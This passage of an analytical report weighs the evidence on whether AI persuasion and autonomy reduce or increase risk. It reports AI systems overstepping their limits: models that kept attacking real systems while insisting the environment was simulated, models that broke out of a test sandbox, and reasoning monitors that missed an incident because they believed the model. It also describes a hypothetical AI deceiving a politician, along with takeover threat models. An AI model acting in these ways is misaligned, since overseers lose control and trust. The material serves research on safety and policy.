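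Deceiving people might take more skill than convincing them of the truth, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. The results on large changes of belief and on sharing fit this idea. A superhuman persuader could erase this advantage by fabricating evidence that nobody has time to check or by choosing true facts that mislead. It might also win over the people who oversee it, which a less persuasive system couldn't do.

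The invented figures below show how this could work. Each honest conversation moves a person towards the truth and each deceptive one moves a person away from it. Deception has the smaller effect at first, but the gap closes as skill grows. The last two columns give the net movement towards the truth per honest conversation.

| Skill | Effect of an honest conversation | Effect of a deceptive one | Net, with equal numbers of each | Net, with three deceptive for every two honest |
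|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | −8 |

When honest and deceptive uses are equally common, people are best informed at level 2, and by level 4 they are back where they would be without AI. Losing the truth advantage can therefore cancel the protection, but people end up worse informed than before only if deceivers outnumber honest users, as in the last column, or become more persuasive than them. Other harms, such as AI swaying its overseers, could also push total risk above its starting point.

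### The case against it

GPT-4o is a problem for this account, because the truth advantage should be easiest to see in modest systems and GPT-4o didn't have one. It dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, but it could raise belief in conspiracy theories as much as lower it. The advantage in average belief appeared when the researchers told the model to be truthful, and a propagandist would leave out that instruction. Propagandists also don't have to rely on a company's willingness to help them, since training can turn a small, freely available model into a good persuader.

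The asymmetries in large changes and in sharing are more encouraging, because they appeared even when the AI was free to lie. But nobody has shown that they shrink as skill grows, as a risk reversal would require. All the participants in those studies also started out unsure, but severe harm may depend more on a few committed believers, or on people who at first find a theory ridiculous.

A change in beliefs is also only weak evidence of a change in severe harm. A person who stops believing that the moon landing was fake is no less dangerous than before. The Kirk experiment is one of the few that measured something closer to severe harm, and it found no effect on support for violence. The evidence for added harm has the same weakness, since no experiment has shown that people whom an AI misleads go on to cause a disaster.

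If plain facts weaken conspiracy beliefs as much as deliberate persuasion does, the protection may come from the AI's knowledge rather than its persuasive skill. An AI that answers questions accurately could provide it without being especially good at changing minds. Extra persuasive skill would then add harm but little protection, so risk would rise with skill from the start. However, knowledge and persuasive skill are hard to separate cleanly, because supplying a lot of information is also what makes current AI persuasive.

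### How far persuasion can go

The late rise in harm depends on AI becoming much more persuasive than people, and researchers disagree about whether it can. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI persuades people better than experts do in studies, but finds no evidence of this outside them, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. Tadepalli argues that AI can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

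*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that supports this. The experiment gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to have such conversations.

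The small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effect was 1 percentage point for quiet persuasion and 21 for an open conversation. Quiet persuasion that reaches 20% of voters therefore moves the total by about 0.2 points, roughly as much as an open conversation that reaches 1% of them. A company whose chatbot talks to much of the population could reach that many people, which is one way for persuasive AI to concentrate power.

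Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, uses a broader idea of persuasion that includes building relationships, spreading ideologies and directing attention. By that standard, Linch puts current AI between the median person and the median professional. In the 2026 fundraising experiment, AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers, but Linch points out that donors gave only fractions of a pound.

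Experiments could also understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers usually have to behave ethically. Linch gives the example of a covert study on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o did better than 98% of users, while OpenAI's test had put it at about the 78th percentile. The study's accounts lied freely, as real propagandists would, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

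There are some general reasons to expect a ceiling on AI persuasion. Humans have practiced persuasion for as long as they have had language, so AI may have less room to improve on them than it does in mathematics. People can end the conversation, and they become wary once they notice a new trick. A chatbot also can't offer most of the things that make human persuaders effective, such as friendship, status or a job.

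However, an AI could be dangerous without hypnotic powers. It could try to persuade thousands of people and keep working on those who respond, or concentrate on a few in important positions. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks AI could soon be far more persuasive than the best human persuaders, and that many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover depend on such persuasion. Linch adds that persuasion short of a takeover could still be catastrophic, for example if false beliefs made people worse at managing the arrival of superhuman AI.

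A low ceiling on persuasive ability would weaken the case for a dramatic rise in risk at high levels. Modest levels could still be harmful, since fraud and propaganda need only modest skill and a large audience.

### Deferring to an AI without being persuaded

An AI might also get people to do what it wants without persuading them in the usual sense. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time. The AI then falsely suggests that a trusted human adviser is secretly working against the politician. Staff reports seem to confirm this, but the staff relied on the same AI. The politician has no reason to treat this claim differently from the AI's earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

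The AI in this story could deceive the politician without being a brilliant talker, but it would need a good record and an employer too busy to check everything. If the politician checks one claim in twenty at random, a single lie has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Checking more claims would help, but it takes time, and rivals who trust their AI without checking could act faster.

Democracies have long survived biased human advisers, but the advisers' employers could usually follow the argument and ask someone else. That becomes harder if AI does most of the thinking and supplies most of the information, or if the other adviser is a copy of the same system. Competing AI systems might expose one another's lies if they don't cooperate and people let them.

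This danger grows with an AI's general competence and with people's reliance on it, so limiting persuasive skill would do little to prevent it. An analyst who attributes all of it to persuasion makes the late rise in risk look steeper than persuasive skill alone would make it. People could also defer to an AI that is sincere but wrong about something they can't check, so the danger doesn't require dishonesty.

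### The verdict on persuasion

On present evidence, persuasion fits a net-benefit reversal better than a risk reversal, though not by a wide margin. Modest systems can already mislead people about as well as they can correct them, so there is no sign of an early range in which protection clearly outweighs harm. Fraud and concentrated influence add harms that better-informed beliefs would only partly offset. Some persuasive skill is still worth having for teaching, health advice and fundraising, even if it makes the world slightly more dangerous. Nobody has measured the early rise in risk or the later fall in net value, so both remain judgements.

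The answer could differ for a particular way of using AI. If most people talked to systems that refused to mislead them, as GPT-5.2 mostly did, honest conversations might greatly outnumber deceptive ones, and risk could well fall at first. That result would depend on those systems and their users, so it would not carry over to a freely available model of the same skill.

An experiment could overturn this verdict by comparing a group without AI to several groups whose AI differed only in skill, with some systems arguing honestly and others free to lie. It would also need to track outcomes closer to severe harm, such as whether people get vaccinated during an outbreak or lose their savings to fraud. Persuasion would show a risk reversal if people did better with modestly skilled AI than with no AI, but worse with the most skilled AI than with no AI, when honest and deceptive uses were about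 as common as they are in the real world.

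## Which kind of reversal autonomy shows

"Autonomy" can mean two things, and they may have different risk curves. One is ability, or how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete without help. The other is permission, or how much people let it do without asking first. A newly qualified surgeon, for example, may be able to perform an operation alone but still have to do it with a senior colleague watching.

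### What AI systems can do unaided

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

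The 27-hour horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time hardly depends on the method, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of up to that size would put the figure between 12 and 62 hours.

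Equal ratios on this scale aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Like any change of units, this affects only how steep a risk curve looks.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Nobody would let an agent that fails half the time drive a car, so the risk of accidents depends on much rarer failures. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks. Real work may also be harder than the test tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from data that two AI companies published. In these calculations, the 80% horizon on real-world tasks was about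 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

### What people let AI systems do unaided

Permission has its own scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role:

| User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|
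| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing else |

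The same model could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues show this with an agent researching the economic effects of generative AI. A user acting as an operator reads the reports and analyses the data while the agent suggests search terms, whereas an observer makes the request and receives a finished report.

The idea of such levels is older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea machines, and notes that a similar scale for driving already supports regulation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that ties permission more closely to ability, with higher levels of autonomy becoming available as AI grows more capable. Autonomy probably does usually rise with capability, because people have little reason to let an agent do work that it can't do. But people decide how much autonomy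 to give an agent, and they could choose differently.

An agent's level of autonomy on paper can also differ from its level in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that users will stop reading what they approve, which would leave the agent effectively unsupervised. They make a similar point about safety tests of whether an agent can earn money entirely on its own. An agent that needs one click of approval would fail such a test but may be about as dangerous as one that passes.

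### How ability and permission can pull apart

Suppose a person checks every decision an AI makes. The person catches half of the AI's mistakes, but also wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. These are invented figures, and they give the following results:

| AI's own error rate | Errors when the AI acts alone | Errors when a person checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.7% |
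| 5% | 5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.5% |

More ability reduces errors whether or not anybody checks. More permission increases errors if the AI is wrong 10% or 20% of the time but reduces them if it is wrong 5% or 1% of the time, with the change at about 5.7%. One person could therefore truthfully say from this table that "autonomy" raises risk, and another that it lowers risk.

The table covers only honest mistakes. If the AI might be working against the person, checking has a value that these figures leave out. A real checker would also probably get worse at catching mistakes as they became rarer.

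### The view that every step adds risk

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people give up to an agent, the more risks arise. Its scale of autonomy runs from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next, through models that choose which tools to use and when to stop, to agents that write and run new code.

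They then examine how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that the risks grow for nine of them. For the other five, which include efficiency and fairness, they find both new risks and new opportunities.

Several of their reasons concern errors that build on one another. A model that gets a fact wrong in a chat gives one bad answer, while an agent that gets it wrong may choose the wrong tool and base the next ten steps on the result. Access adds to the danger, since an agent that can make purchases from a bank account can also empty it. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that the agent can run, so they can block certain actions. An agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches they did not foresee. People also tend to trust a system that is right most of the time, so they are less likely to notice its errors.

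Mitchell and colleagues argue for keeping people involved by citing a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and it took people comparing different warning systems to discover that the alarm was false.

In this report's terms, they describe a net-benefit reversal. They think risk rises with each level of autonomy, but that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones. However, they based their ratings on research, surveys, news and product marketing, and did not measure harm at any level. They also list bomb-defusing robots and wildfire-forecasting systems among the benefits. These reduce harm, so they belong in the risk column, where they might produce a dip in risk that the ratings can't show.

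*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, takes the argument further. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions, and be honest about its own uncertainty, but would not act or pursue goals. It could help with research and judge whether another AI's planned action was too dangerous. If this worked, people could get much of the protection AI offers without permitting it to act at all. Each step of permission would then add harm, while adding less protection than it otherwise would.

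### The view that some autonomy makes people safer

The opposing case starts from the fact that people make mistakes too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that capable AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality, but reply that people should still keep some control. Feng and colleagues think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allow for exceptions. If the information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's corrections may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

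Speed is the other reason. A person who has half a second to respond to a danger can't usefully approve anything, so a protective system either acts by itself or does nothing.

Automatic emergency braking is a good example. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 American states to compare cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver hit the car in front 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars that also braked by themselves hit it 50% less often. Letting the car act almost doubled the reduction, although the two groups of cars may have differed in other ways.

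This protective effect comes from a small amount of permission, and it is the best evidence that risk can fall at the low end of the autonomy scale. The car is allowed to do only one thing, in an emergency, and the driver remains in charge the rest of the time.

### Crashes with partial and full automation

There is also evidence on higher levels of driving automation. In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel within the area where it operates.

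Partial automation has not clearly made driving safer. In July 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by car insurers, reported that studies of Nissan and BMW cars found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. It described partial automation as a convenience rather than a safety technology. The protection against crashes seems to come from features such as automatic braking, which cars can have without partial automation.

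The results for driverless cars are much better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis, over the 56.7 million miles they had driven by the end of January 2025, with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

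The researchers work for Waymo, and the figure for serious injuries rests on a handful of crashes, but insurance claims show a similar result. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, many of which have features such as automatic braking.

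In these figures, crash risk falls with automatic braking, stays about level with partial automation and falls a long way with driverless cars, with no sign of a late rise. However, the figures come from different studies with different comparison groups. A driverless taxi also has far more ability than a partly automated family car, as well as more permission, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the fall comes from removing the driver. Nobody would expect removing the driver from a partly automated car to make it safer.

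Time horizons don't help distinguish risk reversal from net-benefit reversal. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to self-driving, but it covers what the systems can do rather than how often they crash.

We can also learn very little about deaths from the driverless data. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash in a sample of this size. The data might also entirely miss failures that affect many cars at once. A tired driver endangers the people near one car, but a faulty software update or a hacker could affect thousands of cars on the same day, and driverless cars could have an excellent record until that happened. Such a failure could cause a late rise in risk, though so far this is only a possibility.

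### People who supervise machines

Partial automation may do so little for safety because it gives people a job they are bad at. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a task and leave the operator to handle whatever the machine can't. The operator must then step in at the hardest moments, with less practice than before, after long periods in which nothing happened.

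Drivers' attention does seem to fade. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, those who used a system that also steered were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. The sample was small, but the change happened as people got used to the system, so short tests would underestimate it.

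Skill can fade too. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position and recognising a failed instrument.

AI in medicine shows early signs of the same thing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at the centres might explain some of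 the difference.

These effects could make the middle levels of ability the most dangerous ones, as long as safety depends on a person stepping in. In this invented example, a crash happens when the car needs rescuing and the driver fails to do it:

| The car needs rescuing once every | Share of rescues the driver misses | One crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 5,000 miles | 10% | 50,000 miles |
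| 1,000,000 miles | 100% | 1,000,000 miles |

The second car is five times as good as the first but crashes twice as often, because its driver has stopped paying attention. The third is so good that it no longer matters whether anyone is watching. Risk rises and then falls, as it did in the model of software flaws, so the intermediate level is again the worst place to stop.

It is less clear whether this happens on real roads. The studies of partial automation found neither a clear benefit nor a clear increase in crashes. The system may prevent some crashes while inattention causes about as many others.

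AI agents may be worse in this respect. A driver can see the road, but someone supervising an agent might have to read thousands of lines of code to tell whether it has made a mistake. The approver level is probably the most similar to partial automation, because the person has little to do until a decision suddenly matters. But no study has compared serious accidents across Feng and colleagues' five levels.

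### Why loss of control should become more likely

The harm from an accident with a car or a coding agent is usually limited, but the harm from losing control of an AI system may not be. For loss of control, the argument is that more capable systems pose more risk, not less. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. Misalignment here means that a system's goals conflict with what its developers want, and in the worst cases the system deliberately deceives them.

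More capable systems may be more likely to become misaligned without anybody noticing, especially if they do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. They will also be given more to do. People now limit what AI can access and check much of its work, partly because it isn't good enough to work unsupervised. Once it is, using it that way on a huge scale will be very productive. A misaligned system also needs a great deal of ability to escape human control, and even more to take power afterwards.

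The effects of these reasons multiply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is badly misaligned, a 10% chance that people give such a system a good opportunity to cause harm, and a 10% chance that it succeeds. The overall chance of harm is 0.1%. If all three chances double, it becomes 0.8%. If people refuse to extend the system's permissions and only the other two chances double, it becomes 0.4%. Keeping permissions fixed slows the rise in this example but doesn't stop it.

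Redwood Research also offers rough guesses of the risk if a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI that triples the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The equivalent chance is 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold and 25% for AI that can just about do all of the research by itself. These are one researcher's very uncertain numbers, and they cover only the added harm. They start with systems that are already very capable, so they couldn't show a dip at modest levels even if there were one.

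The guesses are also based on the assumption that people allow systems to do more as the systems become more capable. Estimating the effect of ability alone would require a second set of guesses, for equally capable systems that people kept tightly restricted.

### The test incidents of 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about loss of control came from arguments and artificial tests. In 2026, AI systems that companies were testing for hacking skills broke into real computer systems. None of these incidents came close to a full loss of control, but they show what capable agents did when the limits around them failed.

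In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The task was to find hidden information on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The usual safeguards against hacking were switched off for the tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious.

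Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models' behaviour. The models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to keep pursuing the task even if it might do harm. Anthropic had at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It now regrets relying so heavily on what they wrote. When researchers replayed the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

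The company found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for the strategic deception that Redwood Research worries about most, but they can't rule out a treacherous turn.

### Whether more able models behaved worse

Harmful behaviour didn't simply rise with ability in these incidents. Another model, an internal one about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, although replays suggest that this was partly luck. When Anthropic simulated the situation with several models, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

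This may mean that better training can reduce the danger while ability stays the same or grows. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had a similar incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could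 be improved training, or the newer models may have noticed they were being tested.

Risk could rise even if bad behaviour is becoming rarer. If a model misbehaves 30% of the time instead of 80%, but each incident does three times as much damage, the expected harm goes up by an eighth.

### When permissions fail

The incidents also make it harder to separate ability from permission. The institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test, while in Anthropic's four cases the models had access by mistake. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security as well as to the models' behaviour. Both accounts suggest that stricter limits would have helped.

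Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a less reassuring case, in which several OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. When models can do this, the permissions people set no longer fully determine what the models can reach. A low-permission curve may therefore stay low only up to the level of ability at which models can break their restrictions.

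Supervision of AI can weaken too, as it does when people who supervise cars get bored. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the recorded incidents. The monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But other AI monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

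### The answer for each kind of harm

In driving, the evidence on accidents favours autonomy. Automatic braking reduces crashes, driverless taxis crash much less than people do, and no study has found that risk rises again as autonomy increases further. Risk may be highest at intermediate levels if a person has to supervise, but the evidence for this comes more from studies of attention and skill than from crash counts. It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI agents, which do a much wider range of tasks.

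The risk of losing control of an AI probably rises with both its ability and its permissions. There are good reasons to think so, but the numbers are guesses, and the 2026 incidents suggest that training and security also matter a lot. The risk from deliberate misuse looks similar, since most of the cyberattack estimates discussed earlier rose with ability.

No evidence shows risk from any one of these harms falling and then rising as autonomy grows. Adding them together can produce that shape anyway, as these invented figures show:

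| Ability | Risk from accidents | Risk from loss of control | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 52 |

Accidents fall and loss of control rises with each level of autonomy, but their total is lowest at level 2. This is a risk reversal only if the same capability drives both columns. A car can drive well without being able to spend days writing software, so people could have safe driverless cars without building general-purpose agents. If the capabilities are separate, the table adds the risks of two different technologies, and its low point doesn't show how capable either should be.

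The size of the harms also matters. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, out of a world population of more than 8 billion. If loss of control killed everyone, an extra chance of about 0.015% a year would cancel out the benefit of preventing all those deaths. A total that includes both harms could therefore start rising very early, while road deaths were still falling fast. A total that counts only catastrophes would show no initial fall, because it leaves out road crashes.

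General-purpose autonomy therefore looks more like a net-benefit reversal. Agents with modest autonomy are useful, mainly for economic reasons, and nobody has shown that they reduce severe harm overall. This conclusion could be wrong, mainly if AI's work on safety outweighs the danger of the systems that do it. Automated driving has shown neither kind of reversal so far, because more automation has mostly made driving safer.

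To overturn the conclusion about agents, researchers would have to find a range of ability or permissions in which using agents is safer than not using them. They could give similar hospitals or power companies either no agents or agents of different ability, keep the permissions the same, and count dangerous errors and serious break-ins over several years. A second trial could keep the agents the same and vary the permissions. As with persuasion, there would be a risk reversal if modest agents reduced serious harm compared with having no agents, but the most capable agents increased it. Loss of control would still need separate evidence, because a trial that caused it would be too dangerous to run.

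## What each kind of reversal means for classifying a capability

Funders, companies and regulators can't wait for such trials before deciding what to do about persuasion and autonomy. They usually start by classifying a capability as, for example, "safety technology" or "dangerous capability", and the category largely determines whether they fund, tolerate or restrict it. The right category depends on the kind of reversal.

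### A label for each level

A label is most useful if it describes how the next increase in a capability would affect total risk. The capability is risk-reducing at its current level if that increase would lower risk, and risk-increasing if it would raise risk.

In a net-benefit reversal, the capability is risk-increasing at every level, including the levels worth having. Its benefits can be a good reason to accept it, as a town might accept some accidents in return for cheaper deliveries. But those benefits don't make it a safety measure, so money set aside for safety should go elsewhere. The best level depends on the risk weight, so we can't choose it from the facts alone.

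In a risk reversal, the capability is risk-reducing up to the turning point of risk and risk-increasing after it, so stopping too early sacrifices safety as well as benefits. In Case B, the invented risk reversal from earlier, risk is 12 at level 4 and 14 at both level 2 and level 6. A regulator who stops two levels early leaves people in as much danger as one who stops two levels late, and gives up more than half of the ordinary benefit (14 instead of 30).

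| What the evidence shows | Label | Speed up, hold or limit | What people can still disagree about | What better safeguards change | Evidence that supporters owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-benefit reversal | Risk-increasing at every level | Accept it up to a chosen level, then limit it; don't promote it as a safety measure | Where to stop | Each level becomes less dangerous, and a dip in risk may appear | Benefits that justify the added risk |
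| Risk reversal, below the turning point | Risk-reducing | Speed it up, with a plan for stopping | How much to spend on it | The turning point may move higher | Lower total risk than without the capability |
| Risk reversal, above the turning point | Risk-increasing | Hold near the turning point and limit much higher levels | How much benefit justifies going further | A higher level may become the safest | Where risk starts to rise, and what going further would gain |
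| Not established | Risk-increasing until someone shows otherwise | Withhold safety funding, allow useful low levels and pay for tests | How likely a dip is, and which mistake would be worse | Tests at low levels become safer | A comparison of several levels with no capability at all |

Persuasion and general-purpose autonomy both fit the first row best on present evidence, but the last row is the better choice for readers who find that evidence too thin. Automatic braking can reasonably be classified as risk-reducing, at least for crashes.

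While holding a capability near a turning point, people could do safety work, as Carlsmith proposes for the sweet spot.

The label describes only the effect of the next increase in level. A government considering a complete ban needs to compare the current level with having no capability at all. At level 7 in Case B, a ban would raise risk even though the capability is risk-increasing there.

### What better safeguards change

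Safeguards can change how a capability is classified as well as the amount of risk. Suppose that at level c a capability's added harm is c²/2 + 5c and its protective effect is 4c. Risk then rises from the first step. If a safeguard halves the added harm and leaves the protective effect unchanged, risk instead falls from 20 to 17.75 at level 3 before it starts to rise, so the capability has become risk-reducing up to that level.

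A cruder safeguard would block helpful uses along with harmful ones. If it halved both the harm and the protection, risk in this example would still rise from the first step. In Case B, the effect of such a safeguard depends on the level:

| Capability level | Risk with no safeguard | Risk if it halves harm and protection | Risk if it halves only harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
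| 12 | 44 | 32 | 8 |

The crude safeguard makes the world more dangerous at level 4 and safer at level 12. So a company that makes its model refuse all computer security questions might be doing harm or good, depending on how capable the model is.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with EU law, recognise that safeguards take more technical effort when they must reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. One option is to give trusted users more access than others. Anthropic plans to do this with its filters against chemical and biological weapons, from which it can exempt trusted users.

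### When nobody knows which kind of reversal it is

Suppose someone who cares only about risk thinks there is a chance p that a capability behaves like Case B. Otherwise it behaves like Case A, where risk rises from the start. The expected risk at level c is 20 + c²/2 − 4pc, which is lowest at level 4p:

| Chance that it behaves like Case B | Safest level | Expected risk at that level |
|---|---|---|
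| 100% | 4 | 12 |
| 50% | 2 | 18 |
| 25% | 1 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 19.9 |

With no capability, risk is 20. Treating the capability as risk-increasing therefore loses very little expected safety if a dip is unlikely. If a dip is as likely as not, the loss is larger, but still only a quarter of what it would be if the dip were certain.

These figures assume that people can stop where they choose. Suppose they aim for level 2 because they think a dip is 50% likely, but there is a one-in-four chance that competition pushes everyone to level 10, where expected risk is 50. The plan then has an expected risk of 26, which is worse than never starting.

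There is a good case for each of the available labels:

- "Risk-increasing" is usually easier to correct. A funder can start paying for a capability once the evidence improves, but nobody can take back an open-weight model. This label also gives the people who want safety money a reason to produce the evidence.
- "Risk-reducing" makes sense if the danger is urgent, the mechanism is convincing and the dangerous levels are far away. If an epidemic is spreading, a trial that takes five years could cost more lives than it saves.
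- Having no label is the most honest choice, but a funder still has to either pay or not pay, and so ends up acting as if one of the labels were right.

The prudent default is probably to classify the capability as "risk-increasing". Nobody should then promote it as a safety measure yet, but people can still use it at modest levels for its ordinary benefits or run a small trial that they can easily stop.

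Precaution doesn't always favour withholding a capability. Companies that sign the European Commission's code recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. This is sensible for the harm a model might cause. But if the capability might also prevent severe harm, withholding it carries a risk too, and a precautionary regulator would have to compare that risk with the risk of releasing it.

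### Counting a benefit as a gain in safety

Mistaking a capability's usefulness for safety can lead to the wrong label. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned that research meant to improve safety can also advance general AI capabilities. A more capable system may better understand what people consider harmful, but it may also be able to do more harm. They argued that safety researchers should try to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and avoid advancing those capabilities as a side effect.

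Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on a truthfulness test from 60 to 75, and the developer announces a 15-point gain in safety. The method also made the model better at nearly everything else, and models with that much general ability usually score 74. Only one point of the gain is beyond what greater capability would have brought, so a safety fund that paid for the method would have been paying mostly for capability.

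In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found a strong positive correlation for many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore present gains in general capability as progress in safety. But on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

An improvement on a safety test can be real even if scores closely track general capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, one kind of harm has fallen. But companies have commercial reasons to build more capable models anyway, so safety funding may have contributed little. The same progress could also increase harms that the test doesn't measure, so the classification has to depend on total risk.

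### Giving up protection because higher levels are dangerous

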